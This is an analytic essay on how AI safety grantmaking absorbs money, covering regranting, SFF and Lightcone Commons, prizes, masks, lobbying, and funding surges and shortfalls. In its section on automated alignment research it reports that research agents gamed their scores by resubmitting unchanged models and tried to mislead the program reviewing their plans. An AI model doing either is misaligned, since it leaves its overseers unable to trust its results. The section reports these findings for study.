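However, the programme's 13 regrantors gave away only $2 million in 2025, or about $154,000 each. At that rate, it would take 6,500 regrantors to give away $1 billion. Regrantors can find new people and fund them until a larger funder takes an interest, but they can't give away a budget as large as that funder's.

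Regrantors also know many of the people they fund. They find good projects this way, but it also makes conflicts of interest common. A project with several supporters hasn't always had several independent checks. For example, Manifund lists four regrantors behind $115,000 for Apart Research, but one of them supplied $100,000 of it.

One reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* proposed training people by giving them small budgets, then offering those who choose grants well more money and perhaps a full-time job. Something like this has happened at Manifund, though grantmaking has not always benefited. Joel Becker, for example, who made the grant to Long, later became a researcher at METR.

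### SFF's method and Lightcone Commons

SFF also relies on part-timers, but it uses an algorithm to combine their judgements. Each recommender lists where the first $10,000 should go, where the next $10,000 should go, and so on, well past the amount they expect to control. Funders then rank the recommenders in a similar way. Software simulates the result, so a funder can see which grants another $1 million would produce before deciding whether to give it.

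The method depends on how much time recommenders have. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, described SFF's 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz 2026) after serving as a recommender for the fourth time. More than 200 applications remained after a first filter, and SFF nominally allotted each recommender 30 hours. That allows less than nine minutes per application, even with no time for meetings. Mowshowitz has always spent more than the allotted time, sometimes several times as much, but still wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down".

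SFF asks every recommender to become familiar with every application. If ten recommenders each spend five minutes on each of 200 applications, that takes 167 of their combined 300 hours before anyone has looked closely at a project. If only two of them read each application, each could spend 45 minutes on it. Mowshowitz thought the opportunities were much better than before and would gladly have seen far more money go to them, so the strain was not due to poor projects.

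Lightcone Commons, launched in 2026, drops the requirement. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, helped build SFF's system and now runs a wider version open to other donors. Evaluators may stick to subjects they know, and they receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). The platform takes another 3%. Evaluators can expect 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and 20 to 30 in each quarterly round.

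When several donors like the same charity, each has a reason to wait and let the others pay. The platform also addresses this problem, through Habryka's rule that they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor with $10 million to give wants a project to get $100,000, and another with $5 million wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the last $50,000 alone, so the first gives about $67,000 and the second about $83,000.

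Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first round added up to about $24 million. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, Dustin Moskovitz planned about $5 million, and LTFF planned about $2 million, so around 70% of the money would come from sources that already supported AI safety. The evaluators included familiar people, such as Mowshowitz and the head of LTFF, and others who had been outside the main funders' decisions, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. At first, the platform mostly gave existing money to a different set of judges. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided, but it will take much longer to learn whether they were good choices.

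Nobody on the platform can veto anyone else's grant, because Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to share it. Habryka had also seen central rules disrupt funding. Habryka told Austin Chen of Manifund that SFF had suddenly stopped making advance grants to advocacy groups, which left about 25 organisations without money they had been told to expect. Habryka guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million in funding.

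Without a veto, a project needs only one enthusiastic funder to get a grant, so the unilateralist's curse applies. Shared notes reduce the danger because funders can read the objections before paying, but a funder who disagrees with the objections can still make the grant.

Habryka disagrees with Coefficient Giving about more than procedure. He told Chen that grantmaking does not benefit from being a specialised profession, since people who do nothing else lose touch with the work they judge. Muehlhauser thinks Coefficient Giving's staff are good at grantmaking because they have long experience and access to private information about grantees. Each may be right about a different part of the job. A working researcher can often judge a paper in her own field better than a professional grantmaker can, but she is unlikely to have 400 hours to spare for finding a founder.

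### When to investigate less

One reader asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its standard of proof instead of hiring. Someone else replied with a personal impression that AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

Less investigation is often right for small grants. Suppose a grantmaker's time is worth $5,000 an hour, as in the example of creating an organisation, and an applicant wants $50,000. A 20-hour investigation uses $100,000 worth of time, twice the size of the grant. Cutting it to one hour saves $95,000. If that raises the chance of wasting the grant from 20% to 40%, the expected loss rises by only $10,000.

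The calculation changes if the project could do damage. Suppose it might do harm equivalent to $5 million, and the shorter check raises the chance of missing this by two percentage points. The shorter check then adds $100,000 in expected harm, so the 20 hours are worth spending.

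## Spending that needs few new researchers

A donor can spend a billion dollars without hiring thousands of researchers or judging thousands of grants, because computing power, protective masks and advertising all cost a lot and take few people to buy. This is the best answer to the argument that AI safety lacks the people to use more money. It is a strong reply to the claim that nothing useful was left to fund, but a weaker one to the claim that more money would have bought little good research.

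| What donors buy | How much it might absorb | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for human researchers | $100 million a year | People who know how to use it |
| Automated research | $1 billion or more, if it works | Telling good results from bad ones |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | $1.5 billion in one vaccine programme | A target that outsiders can check |
| Protective masks | $3 billion for the whole United States | They help against only some dangers |
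| Public campaigns | $500 million a year | Opponents' reactions |

The figures for computing power, masks and campaigns are guesses from one writer's online list of ways to spend very large sums. The writer thought better opportunities were still available and offered the list as a fallback for when those ran out.

### Agents that do alignment research

According to the list, safety researchers outside the AI companies rarely feel short of computing power, while those inside say they benefit greatly from having plenty. It suggests that the outsiders may lack imagination. It also says that AI agents could not yet do safety research, but that donors might one day be able to spend almost unlimited money on it.

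By August 2026, AI agents could do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model. The agents then shared their results and tried again.

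The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. A geometric mean is zero if any value is zero, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, rather than the 27% an ordinary average would give. This prevented an agent from scoring well by improving on only one benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

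For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the faults were only partly fixed. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 scored attempts and probably benefited from luck, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and the results were similar. On faults like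 these, the agents didn't seem to need an experienced researcher to suggest where to start.

The work is also cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, or about $6 for each of 150 methods, plus the GPU time. $100 million in model fees would buy more than 15 million attempts. A benchmark can rank that many methods, but if a person had to spend half an hour judging each one, the job would take about 4,000 people a year.

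People still have to build the benchmarks, and more than one is needed, because the methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each trial took three days instead of half an hour, the same hardware could test only 1/144 as many methods.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the researchers warn that an agent that pursued high scores more aggressively might hide its cheating better.

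AI companies also have commercial reasons to fix these faults, and Anthropic is already automating the work, so donors who pay for it may mostly save companies the expense.

### Problems that nobody can score

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people judge badly. One such task is deciding whether good behaviour in tests means an AI system will behave well once it has real power. Nobody can safely test this directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

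Training an agent on human approval can make its mistakes harder to find, because the agent learns to avoid the errors reviewers notice and mark down but not the ones they miss. An agent may also make mistakes that no one would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.

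Combining sound studies can still produce a misleading result. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. But if half of each test's misses come from one mistaken assumption that all five share, they will all miss it about 5% of the time. Treating the tests as independent would then underestimate the risk by a factor of about 5,000.

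Agents built on the same model are likely to share assumptions, and in the Anthropic study they often did. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This overlap did no harm because a benchmark could show whether the approach worked. Without a benchmark, a thousand agents might add little more independent evidence than ten.

Human science has the same weakness, but it usually corrects itself. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible ether, then gave the idea up when experiments contradicted it and a better theory replaced it. With very powerful AI, people might discover the mistake only when it causes a catastrophe.

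Automated research can still be useful, since agents can write code, run experiments and search for counterexamples, and people can check much of that work. The warning applies most strongly to a plan that uses billions of dollars' worth of agents to decide whether the next system is safe. The money would buy a great deal of evidence, but people who can judge it would be scarce, as they are for grant proposals.

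### Resolution's $160 million

Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the four people who wrote that warning, then helped found Resolution, the most expensive attempt to prove that automation can work. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, with researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, the group that Manifund's regrantors had supported in 2023. In July it announced a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put that at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit.

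Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Resolution plans to spend the money on leading researchers, AI models that help with mathematical reasoning, and GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments. It will pay well above nonprofit and academic norms but won't match the equity that AI companies offer.

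The $160 million grant required one funding decision rather than the 640 needed for grants of $250,000 each, and it took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Its conditions also limit waste, since Coefficient Giving can keep up to $52 million if Resolution can't hire enough people or doesn't need the computing power.

Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. If it had 60 from the start, at $500,000 a year each including overheads, two years of payroll would cost $60 million and leave $100 million. Spending all of that on agents at $4 an hour would give each employee about 24 of them, running day and night for two years. Whether the agents produce a breakthrough or a backlog of unreviewed work depends on how easily people can tell real progress from work that only looks like progress.

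Resolution's answer is to rely on theory. A computer or a mathematician can often check a proof more reliably than anyone can judge an experiment, and researchers can then catch further mistakes by testing the theory's predictions on real models. But a proof covers only the simplified system it describes, and choosing what to prove still takes judgement. Resolution thinks the best human researchers have this judgement and current models largely lack it. It is not confident that automation will work in time.

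It also admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, because it wants to hire people who could otherwise found their own organisations. It doesn't plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring. The grant therefore needs few new researchers partly because it draws on many existing ones.

If the approach succeeds, Resolution hopes to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million, which would give donors a use for more than $1 billion at a single organisation. The grant shows that a funder can commit a large sum quickly, but it is too early to know how much research the money will buy. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, but it still describes staff time as its main constraint.

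Very high pay is a cruder way to spend a lot on a few people. One idea in the online list is to hire 50 stars from AI companies at $100 million a year each and 200 junior people at $10 million each, for $7 billion a year. These 250 people would cost nearly 44 times the Resolution grant every year. The list also expresses doubt that all of them would come, or that they would be good at safety research if they did.

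### Paying only for results

Most grants pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. A prize pays whoever reaches a goal, and an advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product if somebody makes it. Either could spare a donor the need to pick the right team in advance.

The best-known commitment began in 2007, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who helped design the terms, explain them in *Advance Market Commitments*. A company signed a ten-year contract to charge no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return the fund topped up the price of its early sales. The company's share of the fund equaled the share it promised to supply of the 200 million doses needed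 each year. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

By 2020 three vaccines had qualified, more than 150 million children had received one, and the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. It is harder to know how much of this the pledge caused. A vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and versions for poorer countries were in late trials. Kremer and colleagues made a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body bought without an advance commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. The pledge therefore probably got companies to build factories sooner, but this case is weaker evidence that a pledge can produce something nobody yet knows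 how to make.

A prize can fail because nobody agrees on what counts as winning. In 2020 XPRIZE, which runs large competitions, launched a $15 million contest to make convincing substitutes for chicken breast or fish fillet. Four years later XPRIZE (2024) announced that the teams had come close but none had won the grand prize.

Several finalists felt cheated, according to AgFunderNews' *‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize*. They said they had passed every pass-or-fail test and that, under the rules, the $10 million should then have gone to the three highest scorers. A judge said no team had reached the minimum score, and a contestant replied that the public guidelines didn't mention one. The organisers had also changed the rules midway to give the main sponsor a 90-day right of first refusal on contestants' investment and licensing deals, and several start-ups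 dropped out after that. The teams had spent their own money on products designed to win a contest rather than to sell, and the sponsor kept most of its money.

A clear target doesn't guarantee a winner either. Google's $30 million prize for a private Moon landing went unclaimed in 2018, after ten years. XPRIZE reported that the teams had raised more than $300 million by then, so the prize still attracted over ten times its value.

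The sponsor of an AI safety prize would need a test that outsiders can run and contestants can't cheat, and work that passes it would have to make AI less dangerous. The forum post *AI safety prizes* describes hardware as the most promising area. A donor could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train them. These would help countries verify an agreement to limit training. The contract could specify the cost, the permitted slowdown and how long the device must resist tampering.

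Monitoring may be a middle case. A prize could require contestants to use a weak model to catch a stronger model's harmful actions, with a minimum success rate and a limit on computing power. The post argues that a technical prize for solving alignment as a whole is unlikely to work, because nobody can write down what a solution would look like. A panel of experts could judge the entries, but that would bring back the food contest's problem with far more money at stake. Policy work is even less suited to a prize.

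Prizes require a way to measure success. One reader of *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of prizes, pointed out that if a problem has a reliable score, an AI agent may already be able to work on it, so a funder could offer $10 million for something that $1,000 worth of agents might find. The essay's author replied that agents do best when each small improvement raises the score. Prizes suit goals where success is clear but progress is not, and a team may work for years without knowing how close it is. Building a tamper-proof device is much more like this than making a model less sycophantic.

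Prizes also take work to run. The same essay proposes spending a few million dollars on choosing and defining the targets before anyone offers billions. A commenter on *AI safety prizes* added that sponsors have to advertise, chase potential entrants and give them quick feedback.

A large pledge also differs from a large expense because the donor may never have to pay it. A $1 billion commitment with a 20% chance of paying out has an expected cost of $200 million, although the donor must keep the whole sum available and can invest it in the meantime. But a device that takes years to build may arrive too late.

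### A mask for everyone

Buying protective masks, the simplest item on the list, needs no research. An AI system might help someone design a biological weapon, and masks would help people survive an attack. Three masks at $3 each for 350 million Americans would cost $3.15 billion.

If the masks would do some good and no comparable harm, the field has at least one use for another $3 billion, which undercuts the claim that money had nowhere useful to go. Grantmakers can also use the masks as a minimum standard, since they shouldn't fund a research project that would do less good per dollar. The standard may be low. If the masks lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, as the $100 million programme did in the earlier example of capability spillovers, they would do about a thirtieth as much good per dollar as that programme.

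The masks would not protect against an AI system that escaped human control by other means, or against a small group that used AI to seize power. They would help only against diseases that spread through the air, and only if people could find the masks and wore them properly. The $3 billion also excludes delivery, storage and replacement. If the masks lasted ten years, replacing them would cost $315 million a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving had committed to all its biosecurity work in 2026 as of its last report.

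The full purchase is a poor basis for criticizing the old budgets, because it would have cost more than the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy's database showed for all causes by January 2025. But a smaller version was affordable. Masks for ten million health, food and power workers would have cost $90 million at the same price.

Another proposal on the list is to subsidise better physical security at AI companies' data centres, which would also need few safety researchers. Subsidies work only for precautions that cost a company little, because no donor could compensate a company for giving up a large part of its business.

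### Lobbying and public campaigns

Some people in the field think research has plenty of money but political advocacy is still badly short of it. One forum writer urged individual donors in 2026 to stop funding AI safety research and support lobbying groups instead.

American law makes this plausible. Good Ventures, as a private foundation, cannot pay for election campaigns and faces tight limits on supporting lobbying. Anthropic has ruled out political uses for its new fund's shares. Research budgets could therefore grow tenfold without much of the money reaching lobbyists. The sudden halt to SFF's advance grants for advocacy groups also suggests a shortage, though a shortage doesn't show that funding these groups would be a good use of money.

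Advertising could absorb far more money than lobbying. The most expensive American public awareness campaign that the list's author could easily find was an anti-smoking campaign that cost about $80 million a year. The author guessed that AI safety could usefully spend up to $500 million on advertising, but thought a campaign on the scale of Coca-Cola's, which costs about $4 billion a year, would backfire.

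Advocates have already met more resistance than their largest funder expected. In March 2025 Berger wrote that an organised and vocal lobby against AI safety regulation had emerged in 2024, and that he hadn't predicted "this degree of countermobilization". California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess risks, and the next international AI summit gave safety little attention. Berger wondered whether advocates had overstepped. He thought the original version of the California bill seemed to have provoked opposition from some thoughtful and influential people, and that opposition from supporters of open-source AI had been damaging.

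He also said opposition might have grown anyway, because AI had become much more valuable and had not yet caused any large public harm. His account is good evidence that safety campaigns can provoke a reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction grows with the budget.

How much a campaign achieves depends on what its opponents would have done without it. Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of passing if nobody campaigns. A donor's campaign for the bill would raise that by 10 percentage points, and a counter-campaign would lower it by 15. If the donor's campaign provokes the counter-campaign, the chance falls from 40% to 35%. If the opponents would have campaigned anyway, the donor's campaign raises the chance from 25% to 35%.

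Donations from the staff of AI companies carry a further risk, because opponents can say the companies are paying for rules that suit them. Smaller donors with no stake in AI are harder to accuse of this, but they have much less to give. Any donor can also fund careful drafting and early talks with likely critics, which cost little and might have reduced opposition to the California bill.

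## What happened when funding rose and fell

Most arguments about extra money for AI safety rely on guesses about what it would have bought. Funding has risen or fallen sharply several times since 2022, which allows a rough check of those guesses. When more money became available, grantmakers found more projects they thought worth funding, but there is much less evidence about what those projects achieved. The clearest harm came when a large donor collapsed and could not pay grants it had promised.

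### Four months of the Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with money from the crypto exchange FTX. It supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its staff wanted to test ways of giving away large sums quickly. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had already made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

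Only about $20 million of this was for AI, less than the fund gave to biosecurity or to effective altruism. Still, $20 million in four months is a rate of $60 million a year. According to one count in a forum discussion, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2022 came to just over $70 million, so the Future Fund was on course to become a second funder of nearly the same size.

| How the fund found projects | Grants and investments | Total | Amount for AI |
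|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's own search | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |

Regranting produced most of the AI grants. The programme began with 21 regrantors, according to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022), and soon grew to more than 100, with budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. Staff screened the regrantors' recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The AI grants ranged from $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models, to a few thousand dollars for a student's summer research.

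Staff said they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors found. They also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, on their own judgement. If they were right, a central team had missed good projects, which counts against the claim that there was nothing left to fund. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. They may have been too busy, or may have looked and found nothing good enough.

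The open call better supports the case for small budgets. It drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Staff had hoped technology entrepreneurs from outside their circle would propose new organisations, but few did. A reader pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organisation, so the result shows only that a brief offer of money did not bring in many founders.

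Staff thought few of the regrants looked wasteful or harmful, but they were assessing their own programme after a few months. They had assigned people partly at random to different versions of the programme, which could have helped show which worked best. They planned a systematic review once the trial ended in October, but FTX collapsed the next month.

Reviewers thought about 340 applications to the open call deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund accepted 18% of them. Comparing the later work of the funded applicants with that of the 280 or so who were rejected would give some idea of what the grants changed, though the fund presumably picked the stronger applicants.

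### The people left without money

The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some academics never received promised money, and others tried to pay back what they had received, according to PYMNTS's (2023) summary of a Reuters report. One researcher had to drop out of a PhD. Some organisations were afraid to spend FTX money they already had, in case they had to return it.

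Open Philanthropy then paused most of its new grants for the long-term future, which included AI safety. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it said it would honour existing commitments, prevent damaging disruption to its main grantees and still consider urgent requests. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it also invited applications from people and organisations that the Future Fund had left short of money. Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individuals change careers. Its other rescue grants included $350,000 over three years for research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalise.

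Fast growth made the collapse more painful because more people depended on the money. A forum commenter later guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made sacrifices to change careers and would not have done so without FTX. But most of this harm would not have happened if a reliable donor had made the same grants. The episode is therefore a strong argument against promising money that may disappear, and only a weak one against a larger budget at Open Philanthropy, whose main donors could afford it.

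Paying grantees in advance is the usual protection against a donor's collapse, but it did not fully protect FTX's grantees. An organisation with two years of FTX money in the bank still had to worry that it might have to give the money back.

### The shortage of 2023

In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. For years, grantmakers had told Wentworth they had more money than good people and projects to fund, but within a month or two this had reversed. Wentworth was mostly passing on what grantmakers said in casual conversation. One example of the shortage was a Lightspeed Grants round that had reportedly drawn far more promising applications than it could fund.

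The Long-Term Future Fund's records support this. Its applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average score meets a threshold. That threshold was as low as 2.0 before FTX collapsed, then rose to 2.5, and was 2.9 by August 2023. In a comment, the fund attributed the first rise to the loss of money across the field and the second to worries about its own cash. For a time, it also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had passed.

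That August, the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* described what the fund would support at different budgets. The fund's managers ranked six months of applications by score and added up the cost from the top down. They altered and combined real applications to create fictional examples. Each example in the table is a grant the fund would probably make at the listed budget but not at the next smaller one.

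| Budget for six months | Example of a grant the fund would add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways in which advanced models fail |
| $1 million | $120,000 for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability |
| $5 million | $75,000 for a gifted recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher |
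| $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations, after an earlier training grant produced no substantial results |
| $10 million | $2,000 for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers didn't think would have much impact |

The examples get worse as the budget grows, but none of them looks dangerous. The fund also said it would reject any grant it expected to do net harm, however much money it had. If a funder keeps to this rule and judges harm well, a larger budget mainly means more grants of modest value.

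The scores do not show how quickly that value falls. Managers mostly use them to decide whether a grant passes, so a score of 2.9 does not mean a project is 45% better than one that scores 2.0. The ranking also uses the same applicants at every budget, but the fund said that with $10 million it might search for better projects itself instead of going further down its list.

Before November 2022, the fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months, because too few applications met its standard. By mid-2023, it had more good applications and less money. The fund may therefore have been short of projects in 2021 but short of money in 2023.

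### A gap of $4 million

The shortage was small in dollars. EA Funds (2023), which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, calculated that the fund should spend $6.2 million over the next six months and expected about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had agreed to add $2 for each dollar they gave, up to a limit, which would bring the total to $2.1 million. That left a gap of $4.1 million, less than 6% of what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in 2022.

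Habryka, then a manager of the fund, said the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best grant opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many of the applicants had just finished MATS and needed money to continue their research. Training had produced more promising researchers than the small funders could support, so some of the earlier spending on training might be wasted. Habryka was unsure how valuable funding above roughly $2 million would be.

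The appeal worked quickly. By September 13, the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and one of its managers no longer thought it was very short of money for those six months. EA Funds reported on December 21 that donors had used all of Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match.

Open Philanthropy could easily have paid the $4.1 million itself. It had provided about 40% of the fund's money in 2022, but the two organisations wanted to become more independent, so it replaced its regular grants with the temporary match. Independence was a sensible aim, but the change meant the fund could run short while the field's largest donor still had billions of dollars.

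Some people who replied to Wentworth thought the real constraint was staff. One had asked people at Open Philanthropy, who said they had too few qualified grantmakers to give the money away quickly. Another noted that Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar after FTX collapsed because less money was available overall.

Each explanation could be right for some grants. By one commenter's count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. A large donor without enough staff tends to make large grants to organisations it knows. Newcomers who need $40,000 depend on smaller funders, which can run out of money while the large donor has plenty.

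News of the shortage spread slowly. In *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, a researcher described spending about six months deciding between doing alignment research and earning money to donate. None of the several people the researcher asked for advice had said that the field was badly short of money. Casual claims that AI safety had enough money in a particular year are therefore poor evidence, even when they come from people in the field.

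The results of these small grants are hard to judge. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $316,000 to MATS in 2022, which looks like an excellent decision now that the programme is much larger. But when a reader asked how many training-grant recipients were doing useful work several years later, a manager at the fund could offer only informal checks and a plan for outside evaluations. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, published in November 2024, the fund still expected more money to buy projects of "similar or slightly lower quality". That suggests quality declines gradually just below the funding bar, though the fund was asking for donations when it made this judgement.

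### Open Philanthropy's slow year

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, according to Berger's March 2025 review, or $46 million according to his 2026 letter. He wrote in the review that this pace had been "too slow" and that the organisation was now trying to catch up.

He gave two reasons. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior people, and its earlier technical grants had produced disappointing returns. A search for an experienced outsider to lead the programme failed, and Favaloro took over in late 2024. Work on protecting AI models from theft had also lacked a clear owner for several years, although staff had recognised its importance early.

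Berger's account partly supports the defenders of small budgets. If earlier grants had disappointed and nobody suitable was available to choose better ones, a much larger budget in 2023 might have paid for more disappointing research or sat unspent. The account is also some evidence that the organisation was cautious because of what it had seen, not only because it expected powerful AI to arrive late.

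But Berger also thought the disappointment had lasted too long. Better AI models were making technical research more useful, and he said his organisation had been too slow to account for this. Open Philanthropy was able to hire, growing from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024, though it had not managed to fill this job.

Berger's admission is credible because it reflects badly on his own organisation. But he made it at the start of the expansion, when, as he acknowledged, nobody yet knew whether faster spending would work. He also did not say when the organisation should have started spending faster, so critics cannot use his statement to show that its budgets in 2017 or 2020 were too small.

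At the end of 2024, a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round published a list of projects that could use more money. The fund had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in that round but gave more than $19 million, because its recommenders found so many good opportunities. Even so, the list included the biosecurity group SecureBio, which got $250,000, though the recommender would have been happy to see it get $1 million. METR, MATS and the Center for AI Safety were also on the list.

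Some of the gaps existed because Good Ventures had stopped funding certain kinds of work, including that of many right-of-centre think tanks and groups connected with LessWrong. The recommender guessed that excluded organisations could get money from only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic capital and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. A bigger budget at Good Ventures would not have helped them unless Good Ventures had also changed its policy.

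The recommender offered the list as a rough lower bound on what an extra $10 million could do. That amount would have been a useful addition to the $46 million Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety that year. But the list is not evidence that the field could have used another $100 million right away, roughly the increase that followed.

### From $46 million to $157 million

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on technical safety and planned to give at least $40 million over a few months. By the end of the year, it had committed $157 million to technical safety through more than 200 grants. Berger attributed much of the increase to this call for proposals and said the organisation had changed its approval process so the team could move faster. Other teams were considering a similar change.

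The team had only three grant investigators in late 2025, so each handled roughly $50 million. A few extra people and a quicker process had let the organisation more than triple its spending within a year, which makes the earlier caution look less necessary. However, it might have received fewer good proposals if it had tried this in 2023.

Hazell wrote that as the team grew, it kept doing about as much good per dollar. This is the best available evidence against a sharp fall in quality, but it is an insider's estimate of the grants' value rather than a measurement of their results. Even if the estimate is right, returns could still have been diminishing. In the logarithmic model, raising spending from $46 million to $157 million cuts the marginal return by about 70%. If better AI models made safety research 3.4 times as valuable over the same period, the two effects would cancel out. The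 last grant of 2025 could then be as good as the last grant of 2024, even though each further grant in 2025 was worth less than the one before.

Many of the 2025 grants are too recent for the research they funded to be judged. Blind ratings would be a fairer way to judge it than counting papers, as they would for MATS. Evaluators could also check whether developers or governments had used any of the results. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on tests of what AI agents can do, and by March 2025 the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of those tests.

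The funder's forecasts also changed quickly. In March 2026 Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Staff could spend their time either expanding existing grantees or creating new ones, and he preferred to build organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. Two months later, Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expected Good Ventures to make around $1 billion of AI grants in 2026. That figure covers more than technical research, so it should be compared with the $351 million for AI safety in 2025 rather than the $157 million.

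Very large grants, like the $160 million for Resolution, make such a total easier to reach, but they don't show that the field can turn the money into useful research as quickly as it comes in.

### After the National Institutes of Health doubled its budget

Grants for American medical research became harder to win after a period of rapid budget growth ended. The annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) grew from under $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then stayed almost flat and lost value to inflation. Universities had expanded and trained more researchers, so applications kept rising. The success rate for research grant applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

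In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined this history for lessons about a similar plan for physics and related fields. They concluded that the rapid increase and the slowdown that followed had caused serious problems in the market for researchers, and that the extra money hadn't fixed long-standing problems that put young people off scientific careers.

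Success rates can fall without a budget cut because grants last for several years. Suppose an agency has a budget of 100 units and makes four-year grants that cost one unit a year. It can start 25 new grants each year. The budget then grows by 15% a year for five years, which doubles it, and the agency starts 66 grants in the fifth year. If the budget stays flat in the sixth year, the agency can start only 42, because it is still paying for the many grants it started while its budget was growing.

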